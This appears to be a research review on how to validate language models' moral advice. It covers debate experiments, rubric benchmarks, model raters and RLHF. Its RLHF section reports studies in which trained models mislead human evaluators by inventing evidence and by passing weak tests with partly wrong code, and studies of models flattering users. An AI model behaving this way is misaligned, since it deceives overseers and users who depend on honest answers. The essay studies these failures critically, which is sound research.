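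Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, a statistically significant improvement, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies. After a debate, 21% of judges went from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. After a consultancy, 20% went from wrong to right and 22.5% from right to wrong. More judges changed their answers after hearing a single adviser than after a debate, but they didn't become more accurate.

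The debate group's 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the group started ten points below the consultancy group and had more mistakes to correct. Its final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin, and with groups this small, chance could explain the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Consultancy had a clearer effect on confidence, raising judges' average from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat a rater's growing confidence after one moral argument as a sign of better judgment.

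Carro and colleagues also combined individual judgments into panels of three, whose majority-vote accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after a debate. In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion left their accuracy almost unchanged, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, but raised their confidence again. For a panel of raters, independent votes therefore seem at least as good as a discussion. Language models acting as judges benefited from debates much less consistently than people did.

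### Why accuracy varied so much

The table shows how often human judges were right at the end of each kind of session.

| Questions and advisers | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human advisers | 84% | 74% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Hidden stories, AI selected for persuasiveness | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar science, Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

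Debate led by nine or ten points each time, except in the debates with GPT-4. But overall accuracy was much lower in the last two experiments, and one likely reason is the kind of evidence available. A verified quote can settle a question about a story. In the COVID-19 debates, the advisers could cite reference sources, but in the 2026 debates, judges had no comparable way to check what they read.

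Judges' initial opinions also differed between the studies. In 91% of the human and AI debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started out almost undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose people with firm views.

The judges' training and incentives may also have mattered. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters, ranked by a score that rewarded accurate probabilities. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21. The other two studies recruited members of the public online. Confidence was more informative among the trained judges. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions, judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time, compared with 74% in the 2026 study. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

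A moral dilemma is more like the last two rows of the table than the hidden stories. The rater has already read all the facts about the nurse and probably has an opinion about promises. Neither adviser can quote anything that shows how much her promise matters.

### Choosing between two moral arguments

Debate could still help with parts of a moral question. One adviser can expose an invented statistic or mention a person the other ignored. If the case for silence depends on the claim that reports ruin careers, the opponent can produce evidence that they rarely do. But the experiments don't show that debate helps people decide correctly whether the danger to later patients outweighs the promise.

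These studies would also be hard to adapt to moral questions. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions because a change in people's beliefs would not necessarily mean better judgment. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on ethical questions.

Without an answer key, a forced choice shows which argument raters preferred but not whether its conclusion was right. Because raters accept exactly one side of every dilemma, *S* is always 1, whether the panel is expert or chooses at random, and precision could be anything from 0% to 100%. Separate ratings can at least show that a panel's approval is uninformative.

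A forced choice also hides indifference. Suppose 55 of 100 raters choose the argument that the nurse must report and 45 choose the argument that she must not. Each group might be sure its side is right, or all 100 raters might have approved either argument and picked the one that read more smoothly. Separate ratings would distinguish these cases, with approval rates of 55% and 45% in the first and 100% for both arguments in the second.

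Researchers can keep the benefits of both methods by collecting ratings in two stages. Each rater first reads one argument and says whether its conclusion is correct. The rater then reads the opposing argument and judges both conclusions, and can also answer "either is acceptable" or "can't tell". Half the raters start with one side and half with the other. Raters who withdraw their approval after reading the second argument had approved a conclusion they could not defend against the obvious reply. Researchers could count these raters without knowing which side is right, although some of them may have abandoned a correct conclusion.

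Another check is to pair arguments of unequal skill. Half the raters read a skilled case for reporting and a clumsy case for silence, and the other half read a clumsy case for reporting and a skilled case for silence. Suppose 80% of the first group and 35% of the second choose reporting. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least 45% of people would choose differently depending on which side was argued better, despite seeing both sides. If the figures are 70% and 66%, skill made little difference, though the raters may only have kept the opinion they started with.

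### Marking the reasoning with a rubric

Researchers can mark each argument against a rubric instead of asking raters which conclusion is right. The rubric lists what good reasoning about the dilemma should include or avoid. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and their weights determine the answer's score.

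The criteria cover five areas: identifying the relevant considerations (39% of the criteria), setting out the reasoning clearly, explaining how the considerations relate to each other, giving helpful guidance, and avoiding illegal or harmful advice. Such a rubric makes it harder for fluent writing to earn marks when the reasoning leaves out something important.

Arguments for both sides can satisfy the same rubric. A rubric for the nurse's dilemma might give three points for considering later patients, two for taking the promise seriously, two for considering the colleague, and three for explaining why one duty outweighs the other. A good argument for reporting and a good argument for silence could each earn all ten points.

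*MoReBench* includes what amounts to a both-sides test of its own rubrics. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for a randomly assigned conclusion. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. The rubrics distinguished the three levels of quality, but scores for the high-quality arguments on opposite sides did not differ significantly, averaging 0.53 and 0.55.

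The researchers wanted this result because they had chosen dilemmas with more than one defensible conclusion and didn't want the rubrics to favour any one of them. For rating-based validation, though, this means a high score on such a rubric is evidence of careful reasoning, not of a correct conclusion. The averages could also hide preferences on individual dilemmas. If a rubric favoured one group's argument by 0.3 on one dilemma and the other group's by 0.3 on the next, the two averages would be equal. Researchers would need to compare the scores dilemma by dilemma to detect this.

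A rubric could favour one side if it included a criterion that only the case for reporting could meet, such as "recognises that patient safety outweighs a promise to a colleague". The score would then measure agreement with the rubric's writer about what the nurse should do. The rule against illegal or harmful advice may have a similar effect, since a grader could count breaking the hospital's reporting policy as harmful.

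A criterion could require an argument to answer the strongest objection to its conclusion, whichever conclusion it defends. If one side's reasons are worse, a good grader may find that its argument fails this requirement no matter how skilled the writer is. A large gap in scores would then be some evidence for the higher-scoring side. But the scores would depend on the grader's view of what counts as an adequate answer, so the problem of whose moral judgment to trust would remain.

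Scores also depend heavily on how people write the criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44% of the human-written rubrics it examined did not meet the benchmark's own requirement for generality. Rewriting those rubrics to meet it raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, although the answers were unchanged. A narrowly worded criterion that happens to match the reasoning on one side of a dilemma could therefore create a gap between the two sides' scores that is unrelated to the quality of the arguments.

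Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models covered 84–89% of what the human rubrics contained, but the models' ordinary answers met only 68–72% of the same criteria by weight. A model's answer may therefore omit considerations that the model would list if asked. In a both-sides test, the model has instructions to defend one conclusion, so a low mark for omitting the other side's concerns may reflect those instructions and not the model's understanding.

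Untrained raters can also judge the parts of an argument separately. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), members of the public compared pairs of answers to moral scenarios. The answers came from six language models, lay people and, in the second of two experiments, professional philosophers. Raters said which answer was better at each of five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a clear overall conclusion, and noticing what further information was needed.

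In the first experiment, 590 raters judged answers to published scenarios. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. When the task was to identify relevant features, GPT-4o's answer had an estimated chance of about 58% of being preferred to a lay person's. The second experiment, with 586 raters, used new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Three of the models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated 41% chance of being preferred to a lay answer.

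The raters did not rate the philosophers' answers significantly higher than the lay answers on any task. The philosophers may have reasoned no better, or the raters may not have recognised better reasoning. The comparison was fairly small, with answers from nine philosophers on 12 scenarios. The researchers had also picked the best available answer from each group. Kilov and colleagues add that differences in style between people and models may have influenced the ratings.

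On average, about 73% of raters agreed with the majority on each comparison. In groups of about ten, raters choosing at random would produce majorities averaging a little over 60%, so breaking a judgment into five questions didn't make it very consistent. None of the questions was about whether the conclusion was correct, and raters had to choose one answer even if they thought the two were equally good.

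Before using a rubric to validate a model's moral answers, researchers should test it on pairs of opposing arguments, including clear cases such as the colleague who steals painkillers. If a polished argument for covering up the theft scores as well as one for reporting it, the rubric is measuring how well the arguments are constructed. If the argument for covering it up scores much lower, researchers can look at the criteria on which it lost marks to see whether the grader found a gap in its reasoning or the rubric had already ruled out its conclusion.

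## When language models do the rating or learn from it

A language model can apply a rubric, as in *MoReBench*, and can also score the arguments in a both-sides test in place of human raters. This is cheap enough for a test to cover thousands of dilemmas. Developers also train new models on ratings from people or models, so a weakness in the ratings can affect the advice the new models give.

### Models as raters

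In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a both-sides test with model raters. They collected questions on which people disagree, including 43 moral dilemmas on which at most 70% of human annotators had given the same answer, and 100 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

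For each question, a model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for each of its two possible answers. A second copy of the model criticised the drafts so that neither argument conceded the point, and another copy rated the results. In separate rating, it scored each argument out of 10, considering qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. In joint rating, it saw both arguments and either chose the better one or declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues counted equal scores and ties as neutral. They also asked the models each question directly and allowed "debatable" as an answer. The table shows how often five models were neutral about the Reddit posts.

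| Model | Answered "debatable" | Gave both arguments the same score | Declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 38% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 32% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 32% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 40% | 27% |

How often the models were neutral depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o called most of the posts debatable, but when it compared two arguments about a post, it picked a winner 89% of the time. When the researchers asked it directly without offering a neutral answer, it was neutral on only 21% of the posts. On the 43 moral dilemmas, the five models gave equal scores in 21–60% of cases and declared ties in 1–39%, although GPT-4o was slightly more neutral in joint rating than in separate rating.

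A model's choice between two moral arguments is poor evidence that one side is better, because the same model may call the question debatable when asked directly. Scoring each argument separately is more useful, but counting only equal scores would underestimate how often a model approves both sides. If it gives one argument 9 and the other 8, both pass a threshold of 7. Radharapu and colleagues found that, across most tasks and models, the two sides' scores differed by an average of only 1.13 points, and most scores were high. They didn't report how often a model approved both sides, but both arguments would probably have passed a lenient threshold in many cases.

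Equal scores don't show that a model weighed the two sides and found them balanced, either. A rater that gives almost everything an 8 will also produce many equal scores. The instructions asked about the quality of the response, so a model could give both arguments high marks without contradicting itself. When the researchers read the models' explanations, they found that the models gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to which side an argument took. Model raters, like human ones, need to be asked separately whether the conclusion is correct.

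The same model also wrote and rated both arguments. Other research suggests that models rate their own writing more highly. This bias can't easily explain a gap between the scores of two arguments by the same model, but it could raise both scores and increase the both-approved rate. Researchers can check for it by having a different model write the arguments.

Replacing people with models also assumes that the two give similar ratings. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators and four language models judge 51 debates, some between a person and a model and some between two models. The judges assessed, among other things, whether the reasons were relevant and supported the thesis, and how strong each argument was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, the annotators' agreement with each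 other averaged 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6 on individual criteria, and the best model averaged 0.3.

De Wynter and Yuan call this near-chance agreement, which fits the lowest figures better than the highest. Simple percentages would have hidden the problem, because the models tended to overuse the most common label, which produces many matches without much discernment. One model gave the same label as the annotators 81% of the time on one criterion. The annotators agreed much less with one another about who had won a debate (0.41). They called 24% of the debates draws, while no model called more than 4% draws.

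De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got a better result using a newer model, Gemma-4 31B, to judge single written arguments. Its agreement with each of three experts was between 0.45 and 0.47 on a different scale, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other (0.43 to 0.55). Judging a single argument may be easier than following a debate over many turns, and the newer model may also be a better judge.

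A model's agreement with people can't show that it recognises correct moral conclusions. A model that perfectly reproduced a human panel's ratings would approve the arguments for both sides whenever the panel did, so its precision and discrimination would have the same limits as the panel's.

### How training on approval rewards convincing mistakes

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

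1. People rate or compare answers that a language model has written.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, because it would cost too much to ask people about every answer during training.
3. The language model writes many more answers, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely and those with low predicted ratings less likely.

None of these steps checks whether an answer is correct. Training discourages a type of mistake only when raters notice it and mark it down. A confident explanation that hides a mistake may earn extra reward.

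The earlier formula for a model's approval rate, *θp* + (1 − *θ*)*q*, shows how strong this incentive is. Training can raise the rate by making more answers right, which raises *θ*, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises *q*. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the approval rate is 90%. Raising *θ* by ten percentage points brings it to 92%, while raising *q* by ten points brings it to 95%. Once *q* is 0.9, the same increase in *θ* adds only one point of approval.

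The reward for being right is *p* − *q*, which is the raters' discrimination. A both-sides test can therefore put an upper bound on how strongly their approval could encourage correct answers. If raters approve an average of 1.8 of the two arguments per dilemma, discrimination is at most 0.2, as long as they judge the model's own answers as they judged the assigned arguments. If discrimination is zero, training on their approval does not favor correct answers.

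In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training has this effect. They had models answer comprehension questions about long passages and solve programming problems, both tasks with known answers. For the comprehension questions, they trained one reward model on ratings that Khan and colleagues had collected in their debate research, and another on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in a set, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

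People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the comprehension answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Correctness barely improved after training, but approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the comprehension questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programming problems.

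The clearest evidence comes from comprehension questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model trained on Khan and colleagues' data, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other reward model. In both cases, *q* in the formula above rose by about 24 points. The trained models defended wrong answers by cherry-picking or inventing evidence and by writing arguments that were consistent but untrue. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

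Wen and colleagues had not told the models to deceive anyone. They tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their models. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The evaluators worked under time limits, so the effect might be smaller with careful raters, but people who rate moral advice online often work quickly too.

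With moral advice, nobody could measure *q* or check whether *θ* had changed. A developer would see approval rise and might conclude that the advice had improved. Running a both-sides test before and after training would give some warning. Suppose that before training, a panel approves both arguments on 40 of 100 dilemmas and exactly one on 50. After training, it approves both on 75 and exactly one on 20. If every dilemma has one correct side, discrimination could have been as high as 50 points before training but is at most 20 afterwards. The model has learned to win approval for either side, so the panel's approval has become less useful as evidence.

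Ratings of advice can also reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for excessive agreement and flattery. They took posts from the same Reddit forum, choosing ones where the most popular comment had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, eight models told the writer that they were not at fault in 42% of these cases. The models differed from the top comments in the direction one would expect if they were flattering users, although a top comment can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues also found that human preference datasets, which developers use to train models, tended to reward sycophancy.

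### A model that rewarded its own arguments

A developer could respond by rewarding good reasoning instead of human approval. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested this idea, hoping that learning to argue better about moral questions would also make a model judge them better. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, on the 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* that had passed their logic check.

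The model had to resolve each dilemma under each of five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), for a total of 780 tasks. For example, a utilitarian might defend a man's theft of bread for a starving child, while a Kantian might condemn it. The model therefore practised arguing from an assigned framework, which resembles arguing an assigned side, except that the model could choose its conclusion within the framework.

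For each task, the model wrote eight answers and then acted as its own judge. It compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders and chose the answer with the better overall argument each time. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The researchers used these results to estimate a strength *s* for each answer, assuming that answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

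*e*^*s*ᵢ / (*e*^*s*ᵢ + *ν* *e*^*s*ⱼ)

where *ν* is greater than 1 to allow for ties. If two answers are equally strong and *ν* is 2, for instance, a win, a loss and a tie each have a probability of one third. After subtracting a penalty for answers that were longer than the others in the group, the researchers compared each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. No correct verdict entered the calculation.

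Training lengthened the model's answers from an average of 780 words to 1,078, despite the length penalty, which couldn't detect that all eight answers in a group were getting longer. The model also gave fewer reasons introduced by "because" and used more words such as "must" and "should", which the reward favoured more strongly than any other feature of style that changed consistently. Most changes were in the same direction under all five frameworks, which suggests that the model had learned a more decisive way of writing rather than a particular moral theory.

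The researchers then tested the model on questions it had not seen in training. For comparison, they gave the untrained model four worked examples of the desired behaviour.

| Result | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous scenario when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
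| Accepted the narrator's framing of the conflict | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gave a hedged or indirect reply | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable figure |

Training more than halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options. This is an improvement, since the order has no bearing on what someone ought to do, but a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong every time. The other results provide no evidence that the model's judgment improved. On 1,391 conflicts from ELEPHANT, the model sided with the narrator almost as often as before, and it became slightly more willing to accept the narrator's account of the problem.

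The model scored its own replies for framing and indirectness, so the researchers had the larger Gemma model score them again. The new scores also showed both changes, but they put the smaller model's acceptance of the narrator's framing at 54.3% of replies before training and 58.6% afterwards. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than the percentages in the table.

The fables are the only part of the evaluation with an answer key. The model had to choose the accepted moral of each of 709 fables from five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. The fall of 3.1 points was statistically significant and shows that the model became slightly worse at recognising the lesson a fable is meant to teach. It doesn't show that the model became worse at resolving dilemmas, because someone can understand a fable's moral and still think it bad advice.

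Siding with both narrators isn't inevitable, since four worked examples chosen to discourage it had a much larger effect than training. However, the examples also made the untrained model far more willing to accept the narrator's framing. With similar examples for moral scenarios, the model declared 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, compared with five without them.

The model's greater consistency did not extend to judging arguments. When it compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before. On the pairs where order did not affect its choice either before or after training, it agreed with human preferences about as often as before training.

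De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, and larger models might respond differently. They ran each version of the training once, but two variations, one using invented dilemmas and the other also training the model's private reasoning, again increased consistency without improving judgment. No human raters judged the new arguments, so the study doesn't show whether people would find them more convincing. A both-sides test of the model before and after training could answer that.

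### Endorsing both parties and approving both arguments

The trained model sided with both narrators in 44.0% of conflicts. This figure measures the model's own verdicts, so it is different from a both-approved rate, which measures raters' responses to arguments. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines moral sycophancy in ELEPHANT as judging the narrator not at fault from both perspectives of the same conflict, which it describes as requiring inconsistent moral judgments.

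Suppose the nurse reports the medication error and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to break her promise, and it tells her she did nothing wrong. Her colleague then describes the same events and asks whether he is right to feel betrayed. If the chatbot tells him that she should have kept her word, it contradicts its first answer. But if it tells him only that he did nothing wrong by feeling hurt, both answers could be true, because people can be in conflict without either being at fault. Siding with both narrators is therefore clearer evidence of sycophancy when one party must be in the wrong.

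In a both-sides test, by contrast, the model argues for each conclusion because researchers told it to. Writing both arguments therefore isn't inconsistent.

A model can do well on ELEPHANT while its raters do badly on a both-sides test. The model might tell both the nurse and her colleague that the nurse was right to report the error, but raters might also approve an equally polished argument that she was wrong. Conversely, raters might reliably reject one of the two arguments while a chatbot still tells each person what they want to hear. Researchers therefore need to test both the panel's ratings and the model's unprompted verdicts from each perspective.

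Training on ratings can connect the two problems. If the nurse and her colleague each rate the answer they received, both may favour a verdict that supports them, and the model will get higher ratings by agreeing with each of them than by telling one of them the truth. Outside raters have less reason to prefer flattery, but if they see only one person's account and approve whichever conclusion the model defends, training on their ratings won't discourage the model from siding with both.
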